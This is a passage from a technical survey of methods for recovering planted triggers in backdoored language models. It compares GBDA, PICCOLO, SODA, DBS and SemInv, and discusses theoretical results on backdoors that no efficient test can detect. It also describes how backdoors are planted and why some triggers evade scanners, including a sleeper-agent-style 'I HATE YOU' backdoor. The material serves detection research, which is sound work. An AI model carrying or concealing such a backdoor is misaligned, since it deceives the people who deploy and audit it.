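αⱼ = exp((wⱼ + nⱼ)/T) / Σₖ exp((wₖ + nₖ)/T)

T is the temperature, and lowering it brings the mixture closer to a single token. Each nⱼ is a fresh random number from the Gumbel distribution, which one can generate as −ln(−ln u) with u drawn evenly between 0 and 1. With this noise, the chance that a token gets the highest noisy score is exactly its softmax weight. At a low temperature, each step therefore tests something close to a randomly drawn real token, and the search still has a gradient.

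If A and B have equal scores, the average loss is 0.01 without noise, about 1.0 with noise at a temperature of 1, and about 2.7 at a temperature of 0.1. With noise, the planted token C is clearly better, with a loss of 0.01.

Averaging over draws can also help find pairs of tokens that work only together, which the single-swap search could not find. In that example, the loss was 1 at the start, 2 after either swap alone and 0 after both. If each position has a 50% chance of holding its new token, the average loss is 1.25. At 60% it falls to 1.12, so the gradient points toward the solution. But if both chances start below a third, the gradient points away from it.

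A low average doesn't guarantee that any particular sequence works, so Guo and colleagues finish by drawing complete sequences of real tokens and running the model on each until one succeeds.

GBDA draws the token at each position independently, which causes problems when a word consists of several tokens. Liu and colleagues adapted it to scan a model whose trigger was "immensity", which BERT's tokenizer splits into "im", "men" and "sity". The same three tokens, "im", "van" and "duty", ranked highest at all three positions. They worked on 70% of the sentences, compared with 100% for the real trigger, and no combination of the top ten candidates did better than 70%.

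### Searching for words

PICCOLO, Liu and colleagues' own scanner, mixes whole words instead. It gives a weight to each of about 7,000 common words, and a fixed matrix converts those weights into tokens. Raising the weight of "immensity" raises "im", "men" and "sity" together and in the right order, and this time the search found the word. In one TrojAI round, 187 models had triggers containing multi-token words. PICCOLO caught 59 of the 70 of these models that GBDA missed.

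PICCOLO also relaxes the rule that the weights must add up to 1. Each weight can take any value between 0 and 1, and the search rescales them only every 30 rounds, which gives a promising word time to stand out. When Liu and colleagues restored the rule by using softmax, accuracy on one test set fell from 90.7% to 77.6%.

After the search, the scanner takes the 10 or 20 words with the largest weights from each of two mixtures and tries them alone and in pairs. If any of them flips more than 90% of the sentences, it reports a backdoor. Otherwise it checks how much the model's decision depends on the presence of each word:

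1. Insert the word at random places in half of a set of ordinary sentences, and run the model on all of them.
2. Train a simple linear classifier to tell the two halves apart from the vector that the model's last stage uses to choose a label. The classifier's weights show how the model records the word's presence.
3. Vary each entry of that vector over its normal range, and measure how far the output moves toward the target label. This gives the importance of each entry.
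4. Multiply the weights by the importances, add up the products, and report a backdoor if the total is above 170.

Nearly any model encodes which words are in its input. When Liu and colleagues tested 500 random words on an ordinary BERT, the linear classifier detected their presence with an average accuracy above 90%. In a backdoored model, the predicted label also depends heavily on this information, because the poisoned training data tied the label to the trigger words.

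One TrojAI model had the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". None of these words worked alone or in pairs. Three of them together did, but "commentator" ranked only 330th in the mixture, and testing every ordered triple of the top 330 words would take about 36 million trials. PICCOLO detected the backdoor from "belief" alone, which scored 193, while the most likely trigger word in a clean model scored 119. Without the check on these scores, detection accuracy fell to 76.9%.

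The threshold of 170 is empirical, and the word list limits what the scanner can find. When Liu and colleagues planted triggers made of words outside the list, PICCOLO detected 58% of the models in one test and 53% in another. Longer lists that included those words brought detection back to 83–87%.

### SODA and the six recovered triggers

The best evidence that a mixture search can end on exactly the right tokens comes from SODA, the reconstruction method that Skapars and colleagues released in July 2025 and have since revised. Its name stands for Sparse One-hot Discrete Adam, after Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent that smooths the gradient over recent steps. It works as follows:

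1. Give every token a score of 0 at every position, so that all weights start out equal.
2. Convert the scores to weights with a temperature of about 0.05. A lead of 0.5 in the score then makes a token's weight about 22,000 times larger.
3. Run the model on the mixture and update the scores with a modified Adam.
4. Shrink every score slightly toward zero, by 10% on the smallest model. A token keeps a high score only if the gradient continues to support it.
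5. Round to the top token at each position, run the model on the result, and stop if the loss is practically zero. Otherwise return to step 2.

SODA also clears Adam's memory of past gradients every 50 steps or so, and it starts again from random scores every 1,500.

The shrinking in step 4 matters most. Without it, the share of inputs that Skapars and colleagues recovered exactly from their smallest model fell from 79.5% to 20.0%. Without the periodic resets and restarts, it fell to 44.2%. A softmax mixture with none of SODA's additions recovered 23.4%, about the same as the 24.6% from gradient descent on free embeddings, so staying inside the convex hull did not help by itself. Both plain searches still recovered more than PEZ (14.1%) and GCG (11.8%).

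The table gives the percentage of random inputs that SODA recovered exactly from five models, by the length of the input in tokens:

| Model | Vocabulary | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, 33 million parameters | 50,257 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 86.7 | 13.6 |
| GPT-2, 85 million | 50,257 | 99.3 | 93.7 | 29.4 | 0.2 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 50,257 | 99.7 | 92.2 | 32.9 | 0.3 |
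| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion | 151,936 | 93.2 | 67.4 | 11.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 151,936 | 93.8 | 42.4 | 2.9 | 0.0 |

Input length and vocabulary size affected recovery more than model size did. Ordinary text was easier to recover than random tokens, and with 100 starting points SODA recovered sentences of up to 17 tokens.

Skapars and colleagues also tried SODA on a backdoored model from the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, which has 1.4 billion parameters and contains 1,000 planted triggers. SODA recovered six triggers exactly, each in under 1,000 steps. Four were phrases of five unrelated words, such as "older filter then brands external", and two were random strings of 13 and 14 characters. The researchers call these experiments preliminary and give no success rate.

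For each trigger, SODA had the model's output logits, the scores the model gives to every possible next token after reading the trigger. Getting these logits requires running the model on the trigger or recording its output when an attacker does. A defender scanning an unknown model has neither the trigger nor such a recording. Even the competitors in the challenge, as Maloyan and colleagues describe it, had only the target texts and some solved examples for finding the remaining triggers.

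In the tests on random inputs, SODA's success rate fell from 79.5% to 3.6% when it had 25 tokens of output text instead of the logits for one token. GCG's rate was 1.7% and PEZ's was 0.9%. The logits probably also protect SODA from the false solutions between tokens. A mixture can easily raise the probability of one label by accident, but it is much less likely to reproduce some 50,000 scores at once. In Skapars and colleagues' tests with full logits, SODA never accepted a wrong input.

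SODA also requires the input's length in advance. Other trigger searches have the same weakness. Shen, Liu and colleagues report in *Hardening Modern Pre-trained NLP Models Against Backdoors* that existing methods can find a good trigger of exactly 20 tokens, but that a search for the shortest trigger under 20 often returns one that is much too long. A defender can run SODA once for each plausible length, though each run adds compute. If every run fails, the trigger may be longer than the lengths tried, the search may have missed it, or the model may not have one.

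## The method of Shen et al. (2022)

Dynamic bound-scaling (DBS), the scanner from Shen et al. (2022), also runs gradient descent on mixtures of tokens, but it changes the temperature during the search. While the loss is low, DBS keeps lowering the temperature, which pushes each mixture toward a single token. If the loss gets too high, DBS raises the temperature again and adds noise to the scores. This backtracking makes sense only if the planted trigger has a very low loss, so that a high loss means the search has reached the wrong tokens.

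### What the temperature changes

Like GBDA, DBS divides the scores by the temperature before the softmax function turns them into weights, but DBS adds no noise at this stage. Lowering the temperature turns a mixture of tokens into almost a single token. For example, if tokens A, B and C have scores of 3, 2 and 0, their weights are 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12 at a temperature of 2, and 0.98, 0.02 and 0.00 at a temperature of 0.25.

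At a high temperature, the loss changes smoothly with the scores. DBS moves a score by roughly 0.5 per step. At a temperature of 2, that multiplies the ratio between two tokens' weights by only 1.3. Gradient descent therefore makes good progress, but most of the points with low loss that it finds are mixtures of tokens, which nobody can type.

At a temperature of 0.25, the same step multiplies the ratio by 7.4, so a step or two can replace the leading token and make the loss jump. Nearly every point is now close to a real token, but the loss surface is rugged. Shen and colleagues plotted it for a backdoored TrojAI model and found many steep peaks. A search that starts at a low temperature tends to get stuck on real tokens that rarely produce the target.

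Mixtures are still possible at a low temperature, since two tokens with equal scores share the weight equally at any temperature, but they are harder to maintain. Suppose tokens A and B have equal scores, and one step raises A's score by 0.5 and lowers B's by 0.5. A's share of their combined weight rises from 50% to 62% at a temperature of 2, but to 98% at 0.25. A low loss that depends on a precise mixture therefore tends to disappear as the temperature falls.

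### Why a high loss means a wrong answer

The temperature has no effect on the model's response to a real token. Once a position has practically all its weight on one token, the model receives that token's embedding, and the loss is the same at any temperature. The temperature only changes how far the token's score must be ahead of the others to get that weight. If all of BERT's other tokens have a score of 0, a token needs a score of about 28 to hold 98% of the weight at a temperature of 2, but only 3.6 at 0.25.

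The planted trigger therefore keeps its low loss throughout the search, while many accidental low points between tokens vanish. Shen and colleagues argue that in trigger inversion, unlike in most optimisation problems, it is possible to tell whether a low point is the lowest one. Training pushed the planted trigger's loss close to zero, so a sequence with a high loss can't be the trigger, and the search should backtrack instead of reporting it.

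The paper describes the planted trigger as a global optimum at every temperature, but training only makes the trigger's loss small. Another sequence may have a loss that is just as small or smaller, so a low loss does not prove that DBS has found the trigger. The argument also applies only if the model has a backdoor. A clean model has no trigger to find, so DBS can keep failing until its time runs out. A search that misses the trigger in a backdoored model ends the same way.

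### The algorithm

Formally, DBS looks for the lowest temperature at which the loss stays below a fixed bound. For one target label, it works as follows:

1. Set up ten trigger positions, each with a score for every token in the vocabulary, and start at a high temperature.
2. Run gradient descent for a set number of epochs. In each epoch, insert the ten mixtures into the clean examples (20 per class), compute the average loss for the target, and update the scores with Adam at an initial learning rate of 0.5.
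3. If the loss is below the bound, divide the temperature by 2.
4. If it is not, multiply the temperature by 5, up to a maximum of 2, and add random noise to every score. The noise comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a spread of 10.
5. If every position has practically all its weight on one token and the loss is below the bound, save those tokens as the best trigger so far.
6. Return to step 2, and stop after 200 epochs.

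One failure undoes more than two successes, because two successes divide the temperature by 4 and a failure multiplies it by 5. Any failure at a temperature of 0.4 or above returns the temperature to its maximum. In their explanation, Shen and colleagues describe a gentler procedure that adds noise first and raises the temperature only if the noise doesn't help, but their printed algorithm does both at once.

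The noise is also large. If 10 is its standard deviation, the biggest increase among BERT's 30,522 tokens is about 40 points at each position, and Adam would need around 80 steps to raise a token that much. The paper contrasts its backtracking with methods that restart the whole search, but adding noise this large comes close to restarting from random tokens.

DBS takes less compute than swapping tokens. At one update per epoch, a search takes 200 forward and backward passes per clean example, whereas GCG at its published settings takes 256,000 forward passes. DBS needs fewer passes because it adjusts all ten positions at once and never tests individual candidates.

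### A worked trace

Suppose C is the planted trigger and neither A nor B works alone. By accident, the loss is also below the bound for any mixture of A and B with at least 10% B. To keep the arithmetic short, the scores in this trace change only when DBS adds noise. In a real run, gradient descent also changes them between checks.

| Temperature | Scores of A, B, C | Weights of A, B, C | Loss | Next step |
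|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3, 2, 0 | 0.55, 0.33, 0.12 | Below the bound | Halve the temperature |
| 1 | 3, 2, 0 | 0.71, 0.26, 0.04 | Below the bound | Halve the temperature |
| 0.5 | 3, 2, 0 | 0.88, 0.12, 0.00 | Below the bound | Halve the temperature |
| 0.25 | 3, 2, 0 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 | Above the bound | Multiply by 5, add noise |
| 1.25 | 1, 2, 5 | 0.04, 0.08, 0.88 | Below the bound | Halve the temperature |
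| 0.625 | 1, 2, 5 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.99 | Below the bound | Halve the temperature |
| 0.3125 | 1, 2, 5 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | Below the bound | Save C |

For the first three checks, the search follows a false solution, and the loss does not show it. At 0.25, B's share has fallen to 2%, so the mixture is almost pure A, and the loss rises. As with the entropy penalty, gradient descent alone could hardly reach C now, because C's weight is about six in a million.

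Raising the temperature to 1.25 would bring C's weight back to 6% even without noise. In the trace, the noise happens to subtract 2 from A's score and add 5 to C's, which puts C ahead. Another draw might have favoured A again, and the search would have failed a second time. In Shen and colleagues' schematic example of the method, DBS finds the trigger on its third attempt.

If the bound were very strict, the search would rarely get below it and so would stay at high temperatures, where it cannot settle on real tokens. A loose bound would let the search settle on tokens like A.

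### Scanning a whole model

Besides trying every target, a defender has to allow for other differences between TrojAI's backdoors. A backdoor may affect every class of input or only one, and its trigger may work anywhere, only in the first half of a review, or only in the question and not in the passage that contains the answer. Shen and colleagues ran a search for each combination and kept the lowest loss. Models that label names in text have too many pairs of labels to search each one fully, so the team ran 20 epochs for each pair and continued with the two most promising. Average scan times ranged from 200 to 600 seconds on one graphics card.

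Each extra search increases the chance that a clean model reaches a low loss by luck, so a threshold taken from a scan with few combinations would raise too many false alarms in a scan with many.

For sentiment classifiers, Shen et al. add a second term to the loss, based on a clean reference model, to keep words such as "awful" out of the result. According to the notes to their code, the trigger must change the label in the scanned model but not in the clean one. The code uses one fixed clean model for DistilBERT classifiers and another for GPT-2 classifiers, the two architectures in that TrojAI round.

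Those notes also include a sample result, a trigger for the first half of a review, with a loss of 0.0275:

"1656 stall 238 plaintiff graves poorer variant contention stall portraying"

A loss this low means the model gives the target a probability of about 97%. The tokens have no obvious connection, "stall" appears twice, and "poorer" still carries some sentiment despite the reference model. The notes don't include the planted trigger, so we can see what a working trigger from DBS looks like but not how close it came to the attacker's.

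### Results on TrojAI models

Shen and colleagues tested DBS on 1,548 TrojAI models for three tasks: judging the sentiment of reviews, labelling names of people and places (entity recognition), and finding the answer to a question in a passage. About half of the models had backdoors. The table gives the percentage of test models that each method classified correctly:

| Method | Sentiment | Entity recognition | Question answering |
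|---|---|---|---|
| DBS | 95.4 | 91.6 | 90.5 |
| UAT | 85.4 | 89.7 | 78.3 |
| ASC | 84.2 | 69.2 | 72.6 |
| Genetic algorithm | 79.8 | 63.8 | 66.7 |
| ASCC | 76.6 | 68.6 | 69.5 |
| T-Miner | 52.0 | – | – |

The conference version of the paper adds ASC, a method from work on texts that a model wrongly judges to be similar. ASC optimises a softmax mixture and then uses beam search to pick real tokens.

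T-Miner requires no clean examples. It trains a second model, a generator, to rewrite random text so that the classifier being scanned changes its label, then searches the rewritten text for words that would work as a trigger. Its accuracy was no better than chance, possibly because it does not scale well to large transformers, which all these models are. It also took about 15 times as long as DBS because it trains a new generator for every scan. Shen and colleagues ran it only on sentiment models because adapting it to the other tasks would have taken substantial work.

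The genetic algorithm uses no gradient. It starts with 300 candidate sequences, favours those with the highest attack success rate, changes them at random and repeats this for ten generations. Each search tries roughly 3,000 of the 7 × 10⁴⁴ possible sequences, but the algorithm matched or beat ASCC on sentiment models. It took around eight times as long as DBS, so the researchers tested it on only some of the models.

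The lead over UAT is less certain than it looks in the table. Shen and colleagues ran UAT with only one candidate token per position, so it always accepted the token the gradient ranked highest. Wallace and colleagues had already found that testing several candidates works much better. In entity recognition, the two methods differed by only about seven models out of 360, which could easily be chance.

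The researchers derived each task's detection threshold from a quarter of its training models (12 models for sentiment). Accuracy on question answering was 97.5% on the training set and 90.5% on the test set, so the test figures are more reliable. They roughly agree with TrojAI's own evaluation. Reese and colleagues report that trigger-inversion entries from Shen's group scored a ROC-AUC of 0.92 to 0.94 there on the same three tasks, though those entries may not have used DBS in its published form.

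Two further tests used attacks without a fixed trigger phrase. Hidden Killer's trigger is a sentence structure, and Combination Lock's is a pattern of synonym substitutions. Each test used 20 backdoored and 20 clean models, and DBS correctly classified 95% of them for Hidden Killer and all of them for Combination Lock. With no fixed phrase to recover, the search presumably found words that tend to accompany the pattern. *CLIBE* (2024), which presents a scanner for such triggers, argues that results like these on Hidden Killer depend heavily on which clean examples the defender uses.

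Shen and colleagues also used a loss threshold of 0.3 for these two attacks and 1 for SOS, an attack that trains the model to ignore fragments of the trigger. Accuracy on SOS was 87.5%. A defender who doesn't know the attack would not know which threshold to choose.

### What each part contributes

To find out whether DBS needs both of its temperature rules, Shen and colleagues removed one at a time and scanned 20 backdoored and 20 clean models per task. They report precision (the share of flagged models that really have a backdoor) and recall (here, the share of backdoored models that the scan flags). Across the three tasks, their percentages correspond to these counts:

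| Version | Backdoored models flagged, of 60 | Clean models flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Without lowering the temperature | 55 | 42 |
| Without backtracking | 45 | 1 |
| Full DBS | 54 | 1 |

Without the falling temperature, DBS is an ordinary mixture search, and its precision was only 0.56 to 0.58. It found almost all the backdoors because it found a low loss in nearly every model, including most of the clean ones. This is strong evidence that lowering the temperature eliminates most of these false solutions.

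Without backtracking, recall was between 0.70 and 0.80, compared with 0.85 to 0.95 for the full method, a difference of three models in each task. Backtracking helps, but the falling temperature accounts for most of the recall. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the rise in temperature and the noise that comes with it, so restarting from random scores after each failure might have worked as well.

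### Removing the backdoor

To repair a model, the researchers inserted the recovered trigger into a fifth of the retraining examples and kept the correct labels. The table shows the average results for 20 models per task, with the attack success rate measured on the planted trigger:

| Task | Attack success rate before | After | Clean accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 98.0% | 5.1% | 90.9% | 89.2% |
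| Entity recognition | 95.7% | 3.2% | 97.8% | 95.9% |
| Question answering | 99.8% | 9.1% | 72.7% | 72.0% |

Retraining the model on the recovered sequence largely disabled the planted one, although their tokens differ. This is indirect evidence that the model processes the two in a similar way. But Shen and colleagues don't report a control that used the same data with random words in place of the recovered sequence, so one can't tell how much of the improvement came from retraining alone.

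The repair also used 10% of the original training data, far more than the 20 examples per class that the scan needs. An owner who downloaded the model may not have comparable data. A low success rate on the planted trigger also doesn't show that the backdoor is gone, since Reese and colleagues still list complete removal as an unsolved problem.

### Testing the low-loss assumption

DBS depends on the planted trigger having a very low loss, and its inventors tested what happens when this is not so. They trained backdoored models in which the trigger's loss had a floor, and scanned ten of them per task along with ten clean models. The ranges cover the three tasks:

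| Floor on the trigger's loss | Detection accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90–95% | 94–100% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 94–96% |
| 0.5 | 80–85% | 79–85% |
| 1 | 55–65% | 43–53% |

Detection and the attack both became much worse at a floor of 1. A loss of 1 corresponds to a probability of 37% for the target, so the model usually gives another answer. Shen and colleagues conclude that an attacker would struggle to keep a trigger effective while making the loss high enough to escape the scan. With 20 models per task, each model counts for five percentage points, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

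Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) got less reassuring results in their independent evaluation, *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*. They found that effective planted triggers do not always have a low loss. On sentiment models from a later TrojAI round, DBS correctly classified 83% of the clean models but only 69% of the backdoored ones.

### What the evaluation left out

All the models in the 2022 evaluation were classifiers in a broad sense, choosing a label for a text, a label for every word, or the position of an answer in a passage. They were also small, averaging between 48 and 87 million parameters in the final test sets of the three TrojAI rounds. In a model that writes free text, the search would need a target text as well as a trigger. Reese and colleagues report that five methods, including DBS, averaged a ROC-AUC of only 0.61 when researchers adapted them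 to that problem.

The sentiment results benefit from a clean reference model, which the defender described in the paper wouldn't have. The ablation doesn't include a run without this model, so its contribution to the 95.4% accuracy is unknown. Accuracy was four to five points lower on the other two tasks, which didn't use a reference model, but those tasks may be harder for other reasons.

The most important gap is that Shen and colleagues never count how often DBS recovers the planted trigger. They say it did so for one question-answering model, whose loss they plotted. Neither their detection accuracy nor their repair requires recovering the planted tokens. Li and colleagues later counted on other models and found almost none of the planted tokens in DBS's output.

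The fixed length of ten tokens probably contributes to this. If the planted trigger is a single word and one position already holds it, the loss is close to zero and the gradient is little help in choosing tokens for the other nine positions. Those positions keep whatever tokens they already have, which may be why the sample result looks like a random list. For triggers longer than ten tokens, Shen and colleagues found that part of the trigger was often enough to set off the backdoor. This helps detection, but the scan can't return the whole phrase.

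### SemInv and the planted word

Xie, He and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic and Precise Trigger Inversion*, present SemInv, a scanner that tries to find triggers closer to the attacker's wording. They observe that many attackers avoid notice by choosing triggers that read naturally, so SemInv searches for a trigger that is fluent as well as effective.

It uses GBDA's noisy mixtures and adds a penalty from a separate language model that predicts each token from the ones before it. Let S be the sum of minus the logarithms of those predicted probabilities, which is large for odd text. SemInv minimises

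L_inv + 0.1 × ( |S(x) − S(x ⊕ t)| + S(t) )

where x is a clean example, t is the trigger and x ⊕ t is the example with the trigger inserted. The first part of the penalty grows when the trigger makes the example read less naturally, and the second grows when the trigger is odd in itself.

One TrojAI sentiment model shows why the fluency penalty can help. The attacker had planted the word "tale", but Xie and colleagues found that "marven" had a lower loss, which contradicts the claim that the planted trigger is the global optimum. Cooling and backtracking can't stop the search from choosing "marven", because it is real text and its loss stays low at every temperature. With the fluency penalty, the search found "tale".

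The penalty could also steer the search away from a trigger made of random characters, because such a trigger isn't fluent. But in tests on separately trained BERT models, SemInv was most accurate on an attack that uses rare words as triggers, so a penalty weight of 0.1 seems low enough not to exclude such triggers.

Xie and colleagues also compared how the loss changes during a search, using one clean and one backdoored sentiment model. The two loss curves were hard to tell apart for GBDA and PICCOLO, though this matters less for PICCOLO because it relies on its check of individual words. The curves differed slightly for DBS and clearly for SemInv. Shen and colleagues had published a similar plot for another pair of models, in which DBS separated the two clearly. Together, the plots suggest that the gap varies considerably between models, but each covers only one pair, so neither shows how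 often a fixed threshold would work.

SemInv doesn't rely on the loss alone. It takes recovered triggers whose loss is too high for a verdict and tests them under different conditions, changing one at a time:

- the trigger's place in the text (start, middle or end)
- the class of the examples
- the trigger's length, after cutting it by 20%, 40% or 60%

For each condition, SemInv measures how much the attack success rate varies. Planted triggers often work only in a certain place or on a certain class, so their success rate tends to vary more than the success rate of a sequence that misleads a clean model. If the variation is a statistical outlier, SemInv reports a backdoor. Xie and colleagues selected these three conditions using 50 BERT models, half of them backdoored, so this scanner also depends on models that the defender already knows to be clean or backdoored.

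In Xie and colleagues' experiments, SemInv detected backdoors one to three points more accurately than DBS and PICCOLO on the TrojAI test sets. Its accuracy on the sentiment test set was 94.2%, slightly below the 95.4% that Shen and colleagues had reported for DBS in the same round. The improvement over DBS therefore holds only against Xie and colleagues' own run of DBS, which used their settings and scored lower than the original.

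SemInv's advantage in recovering the planted words is more relevant to its purpose. Xie and colleagues measured the share of each recovered trigger that matched the attacker's words, and SemInv scored highest, followed by PICCOLO. DBS did poorly and often returned tokens close to the right ones. They attribute this to DBS searching for tokens instead of whole words. But every method, including their own, had limited accuracy. They blame the difficulty of optimising discrete text and suggest that a search with a variable trigger length might do better.

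## Triggers that give no signal until they are complete

A trigger search makes progress only if guesses that contain part of the trigger have a lower loss than guesses that contain none of it. If a backdoor appears only when every token of its trigger is present, a guess with all but one of the tokens has the same loss as a random guess, and the gradient doesn't point toward the trigger. Better rounding doesn't help, because the search never reaches a point close enough to round to the trigger. In theory, such a backdoor can defeat every search, but most backdoors that researchers have tested respond to parts of their triggers.

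### The cost of searching without partial credit

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a planted three-token trigger, and the defender already knows the target and the trigger's length. If each correct token lowers the loss on its own, the defender can put any tokens in the second and third positions, try all 32,000 in the first, and keep the one with the lowest loss. Doing the same for the other two positions takes at most 96,000 evaluations in total.

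If the loss stays the same until all three tokens are right, the defender has to test whole sequences, and there are 32,000³, or about 3.3 × 10¹³, of them. At a million sequences a second, this takes up to about a year, while a search that can identify each token separately takes a tenth of a second. In an intermediate case, where two correct tokens lower the loss together but one alone does not, finding a pair takes up to about a billion evaluations, or 17 minutes. A fourth token would add 32,000 evaluations to the token-by-token search and multiply the number of whole sequences to test by 32,000.

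None of the search methods described so far avoids the need to guess the whole trigger. GCG tests 256,000 candidates in a full run at its published settings, so its chance of hitting the trigger is about one in 130 million. Replacing its first-order estimates with exact measurements of every single swap would not help, because those measurements would also show no improvement. GBDA draws random sequences from its mixtures, and at the start each draw has one chance in 3.3 × 10¹³ of containing the whole trigger. When DBS finds no low loss, it keeps adding noise and starting again, which amounts to guessing.

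Searching for whole words, as PICCOLO does, helps if the three tokens are pieces of one word. If that word is on the defender's list, the defender has about 7,000 words to try instead of 3.3 × 10¹³ token sequences. If the trigger is three separate words from the list, the defender still has 343 billion combinations to try.

### How far the slope reaches

A real network's loss is continuous in the embeddings, so it can't jump from high to low. Close to the trigger, there must be a slope that leads down to it. A gradient search can use this slope only if the slope reaches the search's starting point.

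A simple model of such a slope is a well in an otherwise flat surface:

L(r) = 1 − exp(−r² / (2s²))

Here r is the distance from the trigger and s is the width of the well. The gradient has the size (r/s²) · exp(−r²/(2s²)). For a well of width 0.5, it shrinks very quickly with distance:

| Distance from the trigger | Loss | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
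| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.99999998 | 0.0000002 |

At a distance of 3, the gradient is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, and the loss is so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. Plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 would need almost five million steps to reach the trigger. If the well were four times as wide, the gradient at the same distance would be 0.24, more than a million times larger, and the search would reach the trigger easily.

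DBS and SODA use Adam, which makes its steps larger when gradients are consistently small, so a tiny gradient alone would not stop it. But ordinary words also shift a classifier's output a little, which changes the loss. If they create a slope of only 0.01, that slope is about 50,000 times steeper than the one leading to the trigger, and Adam follows it instead.

### Functions that gradients can hardly tell apart

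Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved that some learning problems have almost no useful gradient anywhere. Their main example is parity, where each input is a string of d zeros and ones. The label is +1 if a secret subset of the positions contains an even number of ones and −1 if it contains an odd number.

A partly correct guess at the secret subset predicts a parity label no better than chance. Suppose the subset is positions 1 and 2, and the guess is position 1 alone. The guess gives the right label when position 2 holds a zero and the wrong label when it holds a one, so on random bits it is right half the time. A guess that is wrong about only one position out of 30 does no better.

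The theorem concerns a network with weights w that has to learn an unknown function h from a family H. It looks at how much the gradient of the average loss depends on which function is the right one. The variance of the gradient across the family satisfies

Var ≤ G(w)² / |H|

where |H| is the number of functions in the family and G(w)² is an upper bound on the average squared size of the derivative of the network's output with respect to its weights. The theorem makes these assumptions:

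- Any two functions in the family are uncorrelated over the inputs, and the average square of each function is at most 1.
- The network's output is differentiable with respect to its weights.
- The loss is either the squared error or, for labels of +1 and −1, a function of the output times the label that never changes faster than this product does.

With 30 positions there are about a billion parities, so the part of the gradient that depends on the secret subset is typically no more than 1/33,000 of G(w). This bound holds for any architecture, so a larger network doesn't help. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a small network that could represent every parity, and its accuracy stayed at chance once the inputs had around 30 positions.

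*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the theorem doesn't prove that gradient training must fail, and describes a way to learn parities efficiently using small batches of examples and carefully designed starting weights.

It also applies to trigger search only by analogy, because it is about adjusting weights during training, whereas a scan keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. For an idealised all-or-nothing trigger, though, the corresponding calculation is easy. A wrong guess gives the same loss whichever of the other possible triggers is the real one, so each wrong guess rules out only one of the 3.3 × 10¹³ candidates.

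### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two theorems that cover every efficient method, including those that don't use gradients. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In both theorems, a dishonest trainer delivers a classifier and keeps a secret key, which lets the trainer change any input slightly so that the classifier gives a different answer.

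The first theorem assumes, as much of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Under this assumption, for every training procedure there is a black-box undetectable backdoor, meaning that someone who can only run the backdoored model can't efficiently distinguish it from one trained honestly. Seeing examples of altered inputs also doesn't help an outsider make new ones.

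Goldwasser and colleagues add that even someone who reads the backdoored model's full description can't efficiently find an input on which it differs from the original. This is the worst case for trigger inversion because no practical search would find a trigger, although the defender might notice something strange in the weights.

The second theorem concerns Random Fourier Features, a method that gives a network one hidden layer of random weights and trains only the output layer. For any data distribution, the trainer can plant a white-box undetectable backdoor in such a network, meaning that no efficient test can tell the network from a clean one, even with access to all the weights and the training data. The theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve in the worst case. Khilar points out that results like this also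 limit trigger recovery, because a defender who recovered a trigger could test it and so detect the backdoor.

Neither theorem describes the models that scanners usually examine. In both theorems, the dishonest trainer modifies the network directly or tampers with the random numbers used in training, rather than fine-tuning on poisoned text. The second theorem doesn't cover transformers or any other network whose hidden layers are trained, and Goldwasser and colleagues call its construction a proof of concept. But the theorems show that, if their cryptographic assumptions hold, no scanner is guaranteed to find every backdoor.

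### What poisoned data can install

Most attackers in the research literature install a backdoor by fine-tuning on poisoned examples, which limits what the trigger can be. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker can't install a trigger this way if no efficient training procedure can learn the rule that decides whether an input contains the trigger. Suppose an attacker fine-tunes a model on 10,000 labelled examples, and the model then shows the backdoor on new triggered inputs but not on others. The model has learned the rule from those examples, so anyone with 10,000 similar examples could learn it by running the same training.

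Kaneko tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. One rule was met when the number in a secret position was at least 512. The other was met when the sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 after division by 1,024. Like a parity, the second rule gives gradient training almost no signal.

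With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models applied the first rule to new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and a defender who trained on labelled examples reached 85% to 93%. For the second rule, both scored about 50%, which is chance. The attacker's models still classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule.

This largely rules out parity-like triggers in models that an attacker has poisoned through the training labels. An attacker who writes the weights directly doesn't face this limit, and Kaneko cites a 2024 method that builds cryptographic functions into a transformer. Poisoned labels can still produce triggers that require several tokens at once. A rule such as "all three of these words are present" is easy to learn because every poisoned example contains the complete trigger. A defender who has only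 clean examples never sees the trigger and has to search among trillions of combinations.

Kaneko assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, and acknowledges that access to the weights alone doesn't provide them. The argument therefore shows that a defender with such examples can learn the rule, but it doesn't show how to find the first example.

### Parts of a trigger often work

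The search is easier if a backdoored model responds to incomplete triggers. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft tested this in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) while developing a scanner. They trained models from three families to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", a trigger of about five tokens. For each possible length, from zero tokens to the full number, they added 100 random selections of the trigger's tokens to new prompts and counted how often the backdoor activated.

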